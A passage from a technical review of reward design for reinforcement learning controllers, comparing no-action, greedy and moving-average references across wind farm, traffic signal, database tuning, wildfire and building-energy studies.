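The reference was a farm with a greedy controller that keeps every turbine facing exactly into the wind, however quickly the wind direction changes. No real controller can do this, since turbines turn slowly and sensors make errors. The reference also differs from an agent that sends no commands, whose turbines would stay where they were and gradually become misaligned with the wind. But the agent can't influence the reference, which depends only on the wind. In a simulator without wake delay, the reference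 is the same whether the greedy controller has run since the start of the episode or only for the latest step, because past yaw angles don't affect the current airflow.

The reward begins with the relative gain

d = (farm power − reference power) / reference power.

If d is negative, the agent receives d. If d is positive, it receives d · exp(−3L), where L is the share of power that the reference farm loses to wakes. A gain of 14 percent counts as 5.7 percent when L is 30 percent, and a gain of 2 percent counts as 1.7 percent when L is 5 percent. This scaling stops the few wind directions with large possible gains from dominating training. A separate penalty applies to turbines pointing more than 20 degrees away from the wind, where they would shut down.

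After training, the agent produced up to 14 percent more power than an ordinary wind-tracking controller in the directions with the heaviest wake losses. That controller had the same noisy readings and turning limits as the agent, whereas the reward used a perfect tracker for comparison. A slower planning method that also used the forecast did better than the agent where wake losses were small. Kadoche and colleagues could not say whether the design of the network or of the reward caused this.

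Kadoche and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.1. In the delayed example above, an agent with this factor would never steer, whichever reward it received. The factor works here because each step of the simulator shows the farm after the air has settled. The ten-minute step is also fairly long compared with the time a wake takes to reach the next turbine. The simulated turbines have rotors 240 metres across and stand four rotor diameters apart, so a wind of 8 metres per second covers the gap in two minutes. They write that a more detailed simulator would need a higher factor.

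The low discount factor also means that this experiment shows little about how a moving-average reference would affect the agent's incentives. The agent would keep 90 percent of its incentive even under the previous-value reference, so comparing references in this set-up would mostly reveal differences in noise.

### Why the usual reward taught no steering

In *Helping mitigate climate change through efficient reinforcement learning-based wind farm flow control*, Kadoche, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) also trained an agent with the reward they describe as common in the field. This reward is each turbine's power divided by the most that turbine could produce in the current wind, averaged over the farm. The agent completely failed to learn wake steering.

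Their explanation is that plain wind tracking already earns close to 1 in directions with little wake interference, while even perfect steering earns much less than 1 elsewhere, so training drifts towards tracking. As an account of incentives this is incomplete. The agent doesn't choose the wind, and a high reward in an easy direction gives it no reason to neglect a hard one. The two rewards are in fact close relatives. If the turbines are identical and T stands for the usual reward, then the farm's power divided by the reference power is T / (1 − L), and

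d = T / (1 − L) − 1.

L depends only on the wind, so in any given wind the yaw settings rank in the same order under both rewards. The failure must therefore come mainly from the learning. For a farm that only tracks the wind, T is 1 in a direction without wake losses and 0.70 in a direction where wakes reduce power by 30 percent. Steering in the second direction might raise T to 0.80, so the wind changes the reward by 0.30 and the agent changes it by 0.10. Under d, the reward for tracking is about 0 in both directions, and the reward for steering in the second is 0.14.

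A value function that takes the wind direction as input can in principle remove the same variation, as it can for any weather the agent observes. Kadoche's learner had such a value function, but it apparently did not learn to do this in 972,000 simulated steps. This is some evidence that a no-action reference can help in practice even where a good value function should make it unnecessary.

Unlike the usual reward, however, the new one subtracts a reference, shrinks gains where wakes are heavy, and counts losses in full. An ablation, which removes one part of a design at a time, helps separate the effects of these changes. Kadoche and colleagues retrained the agent without the exponential factor that shrinks gains, so that gains and losses both counted in full. The agent did worse where wake losses were small, but they report no such decline where wake losses were large. The plain relative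 gain therefore seems to be enough for learning to steer. Removing the penalty for turbines pointed far off the wind generally lowered performance slightly.

The effect of reward scale remains uncertain. In the first paper, the power term has a weight of 100, which can change how a network learns even though it doesn't change the ranking of policies. The workshop paper doesn't list a weight for either reward. The two papers also use slightly different networks, and no run changed only the reference.

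The unequal treatment of gains and losses has a drawback that the ablation could not isolate. Suppose wakes reduce the farm's power by 30 percent and, because the wind reading is uncertain, a turn is equally likely to raise power by 2 percent or lower it by 1 percent. The turn raises expected power by 0.5 percent, but the gain counts as only 0.8 percent, so the expected reward is negative and the agent does better if it keeps tracking. A no-action reference preserves the ranking of policies only if the designer uses the difference from that reference unchanged.

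### One reference for the farm or one for each turbine

Plesner's thesis comes closer to changing the reference alone. It simulated six turbines in a triangle, with a fixed wind direction and randomly varying wind speed and turbulence. Each turbine learned separately with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Plesner trained the turbines under four rewards:

- the power of the whole farm;
- the farm's power minus what it would produce if every turbine faced the wind;
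- the farm's power minus what it would produce if only the turbine in question faced the wind and the others kept their angles;
- the same per-turbine difference, counting only the turbines that this one is likely to affect.

For the last reward, Plesner counted a turbine as affected if it stood within six rotor diameters and within 5 degrees of the line of the wind.

Agents trained with the four rewards eventually produced about the same energy, and more than a greedy farm, whose turbines simply face the wind. Agents rewarded with plain farm power learned most slowly, and their results varied more as training went on. Subtracting the greedy farm's power from the reward made learning faster and steadier. With the per-turbine references, agents reached high output sooner still, although their results were more scattered at the beginning.

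The theory predicts this pattern for a reference that depends only on the wind. Plesner presents the reward that subtracts the greedy farm's output as REINFORCE with a baseline, meaning a learner baseline. A per-turbine reference also cancels much of the noise from the other five turbines' exploration.

The size of the benefit probably doesn't carry over to stronger learners. Plain REINFORCE has no value function, so nothing else in the program removed the effect of a strong or weak wind. Several confidence intervals also overlap, and the differences in speed are clearer than any difference between the two per-turbine rewards.

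Per-turbine references also require the program to recalculate the wakes once for each turbine. Turbines that don't affect one another can share a calculation, which in the triangle reduced the number of calculations from six to three and cut training time by about 16 percent. These calculations require a simulator that can return to the same moment and try another angle. Plesner notes that more detailed fluid simulators don't allow that, and suggests that the reward would then have to come from a model trained on data. *Intelligent wind farm control via deep reinforcement learning and high-fidelity simulations* (Dong, Zhang and Zhao, 2021) describes a related approach, using a module that estimates the turbines' normalised power under different yaw settings.

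### Greedy farms running in parallel

Several studies from 2026 use simulators in which wakes take time to travel, and score the agent against a greedy farm. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations*, Nilsen, Quick and colleagues (2026) trained agents in WindGym to control four turbines arranged in a square. The reward at each step was the farm's power divided by the greedy farm's power, minus 1. The agents acted every ten seconds with a discount factor of 0.99.

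Without pretraining, the agents began about 12 percent below greedy control. They were roughly 4 percent above it after 250,000 steps and more than 6 percent above it after 500,000, slightly better than the 5.96 percent gain from using a table of precomputed yaw angles. Pretraining the agents to imitate an expert controller removed most of the initial loss but made little difference by the end. So a far-sighted agent can learn to steer despite wake delay under a no-action reward. Since every agent received the same reward, the study can't show whether another reference would have done worse.

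Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, rewarded three turbines for the relative gain in average power over the greedy farm. They penalized the turbines if the strain on the most heavily loaded blades exceeded the greedy farm's by more than a set limit of 10, 20 or 30 percent. All the agents produced more power than the greedy farm. Looser limits generally led to more power, but the agents with the 10 percent limit exceeded that limit and produced more power than those with the 20 percent limit.

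Clipping keeps the reward from falling below −10, so that extreme penalties don't destabilise training. With a moving-average reward, clipping can give the agent an incentive to lower output on purpose and then recover. That incentive is absent here because poor performance by the agent doesn't lower the greedy farm's output. However, once the reward has reached −10, further strain on the blades doesn't lower it at that step.

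Åstrand and colleagues ran the greedy farm under the same conditions as the agents' farm. Their simulator draws turbulence from stored wind fields, so both farms can meet the same gusts. In *Reinforcement Learning Increases Wind Farm Power Production by Enabling Closed-Loop Collaborative Control*, Mole (2025) trained an agent in a large-eddy simulation, which calculates the larger swirls of air directly. A parallel greedy farm would cancel less of the noise there, because the eddies in the two farms would diverge.

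Sometimes the greedy farm is only a baseline for measuring results. In *Noise Steering*, six turbines had to keep the sound at nearby buildings below 40 decibels, a limit that the greedy farm breaks except in light wind. In FLORIS, the trained agent met the limit while producing on average 2 percent less than greedy control. The standard way of quietening turbines lost 17 percent on this farm, so the agent produced roughly 18 percent more than the alternative an operator could legally run.

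### Smoothing a signal and using its past as the reference

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* divides the agent's average power over the past ten steps by the greedy farm's average power over the same steps. Although the formula contains a moving average of the KPI, it does not use a moving-average reference, because the agent's past power is in the numerator, which the agent tries to raise, rather than the denominator.

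Suppose the greedy farm stays at 100 and the agent lifts its own farm from 100 to 105 and holds it there.

| Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 11 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step average minus greedy average | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Latest reading minus average of the previous ten | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

With smoothing, the reward rises to 5 over ten steps and stays there for as long as the improvement lasts, whereas with the moving-average reference it starts at 5 and gradually falls to zero. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, an extra unit of power at one step adds 0.1 to each of ten smoothed rewards, for a discounted total of 0.96. With the moving-average reference, the discounted total is 0.05.

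Smoothing also reverses the end effect of a moving-average reference. If rewards stop after the last step, the final reading has a tenth of its normal weight, because it is included in only one average instead of ten. An agent with the smoothed reward may therefore neglect the last few steps, but it gains nothing by saving up output for them.

Smoothing delays the feedback. The farm's two turbines are seven rotor diameters (560 metres) apart, and the wind blows at 6 to 7 metres per second. A wake therefore takes 80 to 93 seconds to travel between them, or eight or nine of the agent's ten-second steps. In the earlier example with an eight-step delay, an unsmoothed no-action reward turns positive at step 9, when the wake arrives. The ten-step average still includes the initial loss, so it stays negative until step 12. The agent's observations include the current reading and the ten before it,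 so it at least has the information to connect an action with its delayed effect.

The study aimed to train a controller to withstand false sensor readings. This training changed the worst-case result from a 39 percent loss to a 7.9 percent gain over greedy control. The false readings affected only the agent's observations. Its reward used the true simulated power of both farms, which the operator of a real farm would have to measure or estimate.

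### What a direct comparison would need

WindGym and *WFCRL* (2025), another open collection of wind farm simulations for reinforcement learning, contain most of what a direct test requires. The three WindGym studies described above all scored the agent relative to a greedy farm, so none of them tested the delta-power reward.

A useful test would need wakes that travel downstream, a discount factor near 1, and wind that changes within each episode. Nilsen and colleagues kept the average wind speed and direction fixed throughout each episode, and the study of sensor errors also left out turbulence. The greedy farm's power hardly changes in such wind, so a parallel simulation has little noise to cancel and loses its main advantage over a moving average.

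The experimenters would have to rescale the rewards, because otherwise a difference in learning speed might reflect only the smaller numbers that a moving-average reference produces. They would also have to compare the agents by energy produced, since the rewards aren't comparable. Adding a load penalty like that of Åstrand and colleagues would give the sharpest prediction. With a ten-step moving-average reference and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that isn't also measured against its moving average should weigh about 19 times as heavily against power as its designer intended, and the turbines should steer much less than those scored against a greedy farm.

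## Experiments on traffic signals, databases and teams of agents

Traffic researchers have trained the same learning program many times on the same simulated junction, changing only the reward. No wind farm study has isolated the effect of the reward as cleanly. Some of the rewards were based on the level of a performance indicator and others on its change since the agent's last decision, but none used a no-action reference. The best-controlled evidence on no-action references comes from teams of agents, because a simulator can replay a moment without one agent's action.

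### A junction in Greater Manchester

In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) simulated a real four-way junction, with traffic based on 3.5 months of sensor data. The agent gave a green light to either the main road or the side roads. Once a green had lasted its minimum time, the agent could extend it by 0.6 seconds or start switching to the other. Every agent used deep Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.8. For each reward, the researchers trained ten agents, kept the best, and tested it in 100 simulations at each of three traffic levels.

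The table gives the average time in seconds that a vehicle spent stationary. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation over the 100 tests. Lost time is the delay from driving below the maximum speed.

| Reward | Low traffic | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | 6.6 ± 0.5 | 9.0 ± 1.3 | 16.2 ± 5.1 |
| Change in queue length | 6.5 ± 0.4 | 9.0 ± 1.6 | 18.9 ± 5.1 |
| Waiting time | 6.6 ± 0.5 | 11.9 ± 3.4 | 26.3 ± 4.6 |
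| Change in waiting time | 7.2 ± 0.8 | 16.6 ± 5.0 | 29.2 ± 3.7 |
| Lost time | 6.8 ± 0.4 | 9.2 ± 1.2 | 15.8 ± 4.4 |
| Change in lost time | 8.3 ± 1.5 | 13.5 ± 4.0 | 22.5 ± 5.5 |
| Average speed | 6.2 ± 0.4 | 8.6 ± 1.1 | 15.0 ± 3.4 |
| Ordinary vehicle-triggered control | 8.7 ± 0.6 | 14.8 ± 1.7 | 27.9 ± 6.1 |

Agents rewarded for the change in waiting time or lost time did worse at every traffic volume than agents rewarded for the level. For queues, agents rewarded for the change did as well as those rewarded for the level until traffic became heavy. Seven earlier studies had used the change in delay or waiting time as their reward.

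These agents had learned worse policies, not just noisier ones. With 100 tests, the standard error of each average is a tenth of the standard deviation, or about half a second at most, while the gap in waiting time in medium traffic is 4.7 seconds. Training may also have been more erratic, but a comparison of the best agent out of ten can't show whether it was.

The change in queue length is a previous-value reward, so with a discount factor of 0.8 its return is 0.2 times the level return plus a constant. Both rewards therefore have the same best policy, and the objective is probably not the problem. The agents rewarded for change apparently failed to find that policy, probably because the previous value was partly hidden from them. Each agent observed the last 12 seconds of lane occupancy, which roughly shows the previous queue but not how long the cars in it had been waiting. Two situations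 that looked identical to the agent could therefore earn different rewards. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues similarly explain the weak results of waiting and delay rewards in general by noting that waiting time and delay carry information from earlier steps, while queue length and speed describe a single moment.

Using the level of waiting time as the reward also worked badly, even though the researchers judged every agent by waiting time. In heavy traffic, agents trained on average speed kept vehicles waiting 11 seconds less. How easily an agent could learn from a reward mattered more here than how closely the reward matched the final score.

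Some of the rewards corrected for demand using an estimate of the traffic arriving. Dividing waiting time by this estimate cut the average wait from 11.9 to 9.6 seconds in medium traffic and from 26.3 to 17.7 seconds in heavy traffic. Multiplying average speed by it gave the best results of all, 8.2 and 14.3 seconds. Demand is a disturbance the agent doesn't control, so scaling the reward by demand is a crude way to allow for the difficulty of the conditions without simulating a second junction. As with the wind farm ratios, it also changes how much each condition counts in training.

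### Adding pedestrians

*Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, 2020) repeated the exercise at the same junction with pedestrian crossings and 30 rewards. The table shows average waits in seconds at peak traffic. The waiting and delay rewards listed give pedestrians 95 percent of the weight.

| Reward | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
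|---|---|---|
| Queue length | 10.7 | 17.7 |
| Change in queue length | 11.6 | 19.5 |
| Waiting time | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Change in waiting time | 16.3 | 72.3 |
| Delay | 11.4 | 30.3 |
| Change in delay | 15.2 | 221.9 |

Rewarding the change in queue length again gave results close to those from rewarding the level. When the reward was the change in waiting time, vehicles did as well as when it was the level, but pedestrians waited almost four times as long. With equal weights for vehicles and pedestrians, the average pedestrian wait was 326 seconds with the change and 110 seconds with the level. The vehicle and pedestrian parts of this reward are both changes, so they should shrink together and keep their relative weight, which again suggests that learning failed. The two delay rewards correspond less exactly, because the level version counts each vehicle's delay since it arrived, while the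 change version compares the delay in the last two intervals between decisions.

### Throughput is a change in disguise

The worst reward in the first study was throughput, the number of vehicles that had cleared the junction since the last decision. Agents trained on it kept vehicles waiting 28 seconds in light traffic and 56 in heavy traffic, far longer than ordinary vehicle-triggered control did.

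Throughput looks like a level, but vehicles cannot vanish, so

vehicles leaving = vehicles arriving − change in the number present.

If the agent cannot affect arrivals, rewarding throughput amounts to rewarding the fall in the number of vehicles present since the last decision. This is a previous-value reward with added noise from random arrivals.

Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained an agent to set the length of each green light, between 15 and 60 seconds, at a simulated junction in Kuwait. The full reward added throughput and subtracted queue length and waiting time. Alsaqabi then retrained the agent without one or both of the penalties and averaged the results over three demand levels.

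| Controller | Average delay per vehicle (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Agent, full reward | 27.8 |
| Agent, no waiting penalty | 30.7 |
| Agent, no queue penalty | 32.7 |
| Agent, throughput only | 76.6 |
| Queue-responsive rule | 41.9 |
| Fixed timing | 49.1 |

The agent beat both conventional controllers with either penalty alone. With neither penalty, it did much worse than a fixed timetable. Alsaqabi attributes this to the agent no longer having any signal of congestion.

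A second cause is probably that discounting applies once per decision, while the agent decides how long each interval lasts. With the three-second clearance after every green, an interval lasts between 18 and 63 seconds. At a steady arrival rate, the agent can count 3.5 times as many vehicles per decision by always choosing the longest green rather than the shortest, even though the junction serves no more vehicles over the day. In Alsaqabi's main experiment, all the controllers served about 36,225 vehicles in 24 hours. Because the agent can change the number of arrivals per decision, arrivals no longer cancel when it compares policies. Any plant in which the agent chooses the time between its decisions could have this problem. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton also note that queue, delay, waiting and throughput rewards depend on the length of the phase that produced them.

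### A database tuner with two references

A database has hundreds of settings, such as how much memory it reserves for recently used data. *An End-to-End Automatic Cloud Database Tuning System Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced CDBTune, an agent that adjusts these settings by trial and error. Its reward compares each trial with both the initial settings and the previous trial.

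Let x be throughput divided by throughput under the initial settings, and y be throughput divided by that of the previous trial. The reward for throughput is

- (x² − 1) · y, if x is above 1;
- −((2 − x)² − 1) · |2 − y|, if x is 1 or less.

If the result is positive but throughput has fallen since the previous trial, the reward becomes zero. A matching formula calculates a reward for latency, the time a request takes, and the total reward is a weighted sum of the throughput and latency rewards.

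The tuner measures throughput under the initial settings once and uses it as the no-action reference for the whole episode. This keeps the reward from fading, so a tuner that stays 20 percent above the initial throughput earns 0.44 at every trial. The comparison with the previous trial adds a bonus for progress, so moving from 10 to 20 percent above the initial throughput earns 0.48.

Multiplying the two comparisons can still reward a deliberate drop in throughput. If the best settings raise throughput to z times its initial value, holding them earns z² − 1 per trial. Alternating between them and the initial settings earns (z² − 1) · z on every second trial and zero on the others, which is more on average when z exceeds 2.

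Wang, Basu and colleagues (2025) measured a gain of that size in *DOT*. On one standard workload, throughput rose by a factor of 2.6, from about 609 transactions per second with default settings to 1,589 with the best settings found in a search over five of them. Holding the best settings would earn 5.8 per trial, while alternating between them and the defaults would earn 15.2 every second trial, or 7.6 on average. Alternating can earn more because some rewards are replaced with zero, which has much the same effect as clipping under a moving-average reference. This would do little harm in a tuner that keeps the best settings it has found and discards the rest, but a plant controller with the same reward would lose output in every cycle.

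Measurement noise also affects the two comparisons differently. Wang and colleagues ran three workloads ten times each on an unchanged database. The results varied by 6.2 and 4.4 percent on two transaction workloads and by 0.5 percent on an analytical one. At 6.2 percent, a ratio of two single trials has an error of about 8.8 percent, so a real gain of 5 percent would often look like a loss. Averaging ten runs under the initial settings would reduce the error in that reference to 2 percent. But a reference that is never remeasured goes out of date if the workload changes, because the tuner then compares throughput under the new workload with what the initial settings achieved under the old one.

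Recent comparisons provide little evidence about the reward itself because they test whole tuners against each other. Wang and colleagues criticise CDBTune for needing considerable expertise and thousands of good samples. Their own tuner uses a different search method and is designed to work without advance training. The default settings can also provide a limit instead of a reward. *Automatic Configuration Tuning on Cloud Database* (Zhang and Babar, 2024) reports that a tuner called OnlineTune uses performance under the default configuration as its safety threshold.

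### Adding improvement to the level

The controller in *HOFLON* adds its two comparisons instead of multiplying them. Besides changing paper grades, it starts up a simulated polymer reactor, where it has to bring the polymer concentration and the temperature to their targets. With both scaled so that the target is 1, and e denoting the sum of the two squared errors, the reward at each half-hour step is

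a · [−e(t) + exp(−e(t)/0.0025)] + [e(t−1) − e(t)] − penalty for abrupt moves,

where a is a fixed weight. The first bracket is a level term and the second is a previous-value term.

The reactor starts without polymer, so e starts at 1 and the improvement terms can add at most 1 over the whole start-up. The level term, however, adds reward at every step. With a weight of 1, it adds about 100 over the remaining steps if the reactor reaches its target halfway through the 200 steps. Its exponential part rewards precision, falling from 1 on target to 0.37 when one variable is 5 percent off and to 0.02 when it is 10 percent off. Far from the target, the exponential part is almost flat, so early guidance has to come from the squared error and the improvement term.

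HOFLON learned from records of earlier runs, which for the reactor were 100 simulated start-ups under conventional controllers. In both plants, it earned a higher average total reward than the best recorded run, and it also beat a leading method for learning from stored data. These comparisons test the learning method but do not measure what the improvement term contributes.

### The team's result without one agent

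When several agents share a reward, each one's signal contains the effects of all the others' actions. Wolpert and Tumer proposed the difference reward in 1999 to isolate one agent's contribution:

difference reward = team outcome − team outcome had this agent taken a default action while the others acted as they did.

If three fire crews save 30 hectares together and would have saved 22 without the first crew, the first crew gets a reward of 8. If two crews soak the same patch of ground, neither gets a reward for it, because the other crew would have soaked it anyway. Plesner's per-turbine wind farm reward has the same form.

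The difference reward applies a one-step no-action reference to a team, so it ranks an agent's actions correctly by their immediate effect but does not account for delayed effects.

Computing it takes an extra simulation for every agent at every step. Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) in 2018 as a substitute that needs less computation. COMA trains a network, called a critic, to predict the team's return for each action an agent could take, given what the other agents are doing. The agent's credit is the prediction for its chosen action minus the average prediction for all its actions, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose the critic predicts 10, 12 and 6 for three actions that the agent takes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 9.8, so the second action gets a credit of 2.2. COMA thus compares an action with the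 agent's usual behaviour rather than with inaction, and it subtracts the average inside the learning algorithm, as a learner baseline.

### Replaying wildfires

Moghaddasi (2026) compared exact difference rewards with COMA's estimates in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. Fire spreads randomly across a 64-by-64 grid, and four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft try to contain it for up to 100 steps. The simulator can save its state at any moment, including that of its random number generator. To calculate an agent's difference reward, it replays one step with the same random numbers but without the water that the agent applied or the ground that it cleared.

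Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each kind of feedback and tested every team on 30 new fires. All the teams used the same learning algorithm, apart from the changes that COMA's credit requires. The burn score measures how long cells burned, averaged over the map, so lower is better. The last column gives results for a version in which ground crews had to carry and refill their water and could also start a fireline (a strip cleared of fuel) from burned ground.

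| Feedback to each agent | Burn score (%) | With both rule changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6 | 21.2 |
| Local reward for treating cells at or beside the fire | 24.7 | 17.5 |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9 | 11.3 |
| COMA-style credit | 27.0 | not reported |

Moghaddasi paired the teams by random seed, and the difference reward beat the shared and local rewards in all eight pairs under both sets of rules. Individual feedback explains only part of the gain, because the local reward also gives each agent its own signal, but agents receive it for treating ground near the fire even if this saves nothing.

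Replaying a single step still lets agents learn to prepare. An agent gets no immediate reward for moving, but the learning algorithm adds later rewards to the return of each earlier action. If a crew walks for three steps and then prevents 0.5 units of burning, its first step towards the fire gets a return of about 0.49 at the benchmark's discount factor of 0.99. But a crew never gets credit for a fireline that stops the fire ten steps later, because the replay of that later step also includes the line. On one fire that Moghaddasi chose in advance, ground crews trained this way preferred to wet burning cells immediately.

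The reward also has the flaw seen with the overflowing tank. Agents earn credit for the burning they prevent at each step and lose nothing for burning that continues regardless, so in principle a team could earn more by keeping a fire alive. Burn scores were still lower with this reward, so the incentive did not cancel out its benefit. In the test on a fire chosen in advance, crews trained with difference rewards had put the fire out by step 69, while under the shared reward and COMA-style credit it was still spreading at step 100.

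Sharing the random events between the two branches was essential. In a test under slightly different rules, giving each branch independent fires made the variance of the credit 934 times larger and nearly half of the sampled credits negative, although applying water or clearing ground can never increase burning in this simulator.

### A good forecast of the total, a poor estimate of the difference

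COMA's result was weak even though its critics predicted the team's return well. Moghaddasi examined four trained critics, which explained 91 to 95 percent of the variance in returns. To check the credit they assigned to an agent, Moghaddasi used the simulator to replay each of the agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the fire, 16 times per action. The errors in the critics' credit were 9 to 16 times as large as the credit measured by replay. When Moghaddasi replayed actions from earlier moments, 64 times each to reduce noise, the ratio rose to between 20 and 42.

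One agent's action changes the team's return far less than the random spread of the fire does. A critic can therefore predict the return well and still make errors much larger than the difference in return between two actions. The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before any training.

COMA did poorly partly because four of its eight teams stopped learning when their networks' outputs moved beyond a fixed limit. Without the limit, it still did poorly, scoring 27.3 percent against 26.6 percent for the shared reward. Moghaddasi tried 256 replays per action for one critic, but the results were still too noisy to show which of an agent's actions was best.

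### Choosing the default action

A difference reward requires a default for comparison. In the wildfire test, Moghaddasi compared three defaults: deleting an agent's water or fireline, making the same move without applying either, and staying in place. All three gave the same immediate credit in 256 sampled cases. However, staying in place changed positions in 243 of them, so longer replays could diverge.

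Choosing a default action is harder when actions are continuous, as most plant settings are. Huang (2027), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, draws the default at random from the agent's own past actions. The method, called SAFE, then uses a critic to estimate what the team's return would be if the agent took that action instead. The designer doesn't have to choose a default for each task, and the critic doesn't have to evaluate actions that were rare in its training data.

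Huang tested SAFE on simulated cars that had to drive close together and avoid oncoming vehicles. With three cars and two obstacles, the collision rate was 6.7 percent, compared with 76 percent or more for five other methods. Most of that gap is weak evidence about the effect of the default action, because the methods built for discrete actions could only give coarse commands such as "left lane", while SAFE controlled the steering angle. In a second comparison, where every method had continuous steering, SAFE still did best, ahead of versions whose default action was zero steering or the mean of 32 past actions.

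It is unclear why the default should matter so much here. Subtracting a value that doesn't depend on an agent's own action cannot change which way that agent should adjust its steering. Huang ran each experiment only three times, so chance may explain some of the difference.

A default action taken from past behaviour also changes as the agent learns. Two of the cars at first most often steered almost straight, but after 100,000 episodes their most common action was a slight left turn. This is harmless inside the learning algorithm, because the default only helps to judge each action. If a designer put the same comparison into a plant's reward, an agent that had learned to choose a good setting habitually would receive almost no reward for keeping it, as it would under a moving average.

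## Estimating the no-action value on a real plant

Moghaddasi could replay a moment of a simulated wildfire without one agent's action. On a real plant, each hour happens only once, with or without the agent in control, so an operator has to estimate any no-action reference.

Most field trials have needed an estimate of the no-action value only for evaluation. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers describing 206 tests of advanced heating and cooling control. Sixteen of the papers used reinforcement learning, and most of those rewarded the agent directly for low energy use or cost. The others used model predictive control, in which a program uses a model of the building to plan some hours ahead and replans at every step. In both cases, researchers did not estimate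 how much energy the old controller would have used until they calculated the savings. A no-action reward would rely on the same estimates and be subject to the same errors.

### A simulator beside the plant

An operator can feed the real plant's weather and demand into a simulated copy, let the old controller run the copy, and subtract the simulated KPI from the real one. This assumes that the copy responds as the plant would and that the agent doesn't influence the inputs.

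*Reward*, a documentation page for the power-grid simulator Grid2Op, explains that a reward function can simulate the effect of an action, and the software includes a do-nothing action. These simulations use forecasts, so if a designer subtracted a do-nothing KPI based on forecast demand from the KPI under actual demand, any forecast error would enter the reward. Simulating both the chosen action and the do-nothing action with the same forecast would cancel much of that error.

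Lademann and colleagues report errors of 6 percent for electricity and 5 percent for gas in a two-day check of the research factory's simulator. Several parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges during calibration, which suggests faults in the model or the measurements. The errors also look systematic, so a longer comparison would probably not average them away. The agent acts every three minutes, so two days contain 960 steps. If errors were independent from step to step, their standard deviation would have to be almost twice the average consumption per step to produce a typical error of 6 percent in the two-day total.

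Khabbazi and colleagues put the usual savings from advanced control at 10 to 20 percent and say that building models have errors of comparable size. The table shows how a 6 percent error in the reference affects estimates of savings of different sizes, with all values given as percentages of the old controller's true energy use.

| True saving | Estimated saving, reference 6% too low | Estimated saving, reference 6% too high |
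|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | 11 |
| 9 | 3 | 15 |
| 13 | 7 | 19 |
| 20 | 14 | 26 |

The factory's results illustrate the danger. The real agent's cost was 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, 4 percent more than the real rule-based controller's 8.3 cents. Compared with the simulated rule-based controller's 8.8 cents, it would look like a 2 percent saving. The efficiency comparison also reverses. The real agent reached 72.4 percent, which is below the real controller's 74.7 percent but above the simulated controller's 69.7 percent. Different conditions in the short real trial may explain part of the gap.

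Simulated references may also overstate the new controller's savings. In tests in commercial buildings, energy savings averaged 23 percent with a simulated baseline and 17 percent with a measured one. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that researchers who tune a model by hand can unconsciously make the old controller look worse, but the review had too few simulated baselines for a statistical test. Only 9 percent of the papers they reviewed gave confidence intervals for their savings.

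More detailed simulators might be more accurate, but they are often too slow for training. *Noise Steering* uses the detailed wind farm simulator only to test the finished policies, because training in it would take too much computing.

### A model fitted to the old controller's records

A designer can instead fit a statistical model to records from before the agent was installed, and use it to predict what the KPI would have been under the old controller, given the weather and other inputs. This assumes that the plant has not changed and that new conditions resemble the recorded ones.

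Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings*, used an estimate of this kind in the reward. Their agent changes the target temperature of the air supplied to a three-storey university building by up to 2°F every half hour. Neural networks trained on the building's records predict its heating and cooling energy use. The reward is the predicted use with the old controller's setting minus the predicted use with the agent's, plus a term for comfort. They tested the agent in a model built from the records rather than in the live building.

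Comparing two predictions can be more accurate than comparing a prediction with a meter reading. Suppose the building would use 100 units under the old controller and uses 90 under the agent, and the networks overestimate both by 6 percent. The predicted saving is 106 − 95.4 = 10.6, close to the true 10. Subtracting a meter reading of 90 from 106 would give 16. But when the agent's energy use is predicted rather than metered, the agent can earn reward by finding settings for which the networks wrongly predict low consumption.

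The networks also have to learn what the settings do, and an old controller's records may not contain that information. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from a controller with fixed rules, which had repeated many of the same actions. Networks trained on these records predicted energy use well, but their predictions often did not change when the engineers varied the actions. With such a network, the energy term in Naug and colleagues' reward would be near zero whatever the agent did. A model that only predicts energy use under the old controller avoids this problem because it never has to predict the effect of a new action.

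### A neighbour left alone

The reference can also come from a similar unit that the agent does not control. The two units don't have to perform equally well, since a constant difference between them doesn't affect the ranking of policies. But they must be subject to the same disturbances, and the agent must not affect the reference unit. Two identical buildings side by side would be ideal, but Khabbazi and colleagues describe such test sites as nearly nonexistent.

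Rooms or floors of one building are easier to find, but heat flows between them. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, proved how much this can overstate savings when researchers control some rooms and count only those rooms' savings. If a controller lets a room run colder, heat flows in from next door, and the neighbour's heating has to replace it. The overstatement is the temperature reduction times the thermal conductance between the rooms times the price of heat, added up over time. For a room with no contact with the outdoors, all the apparent savings are fictitious.

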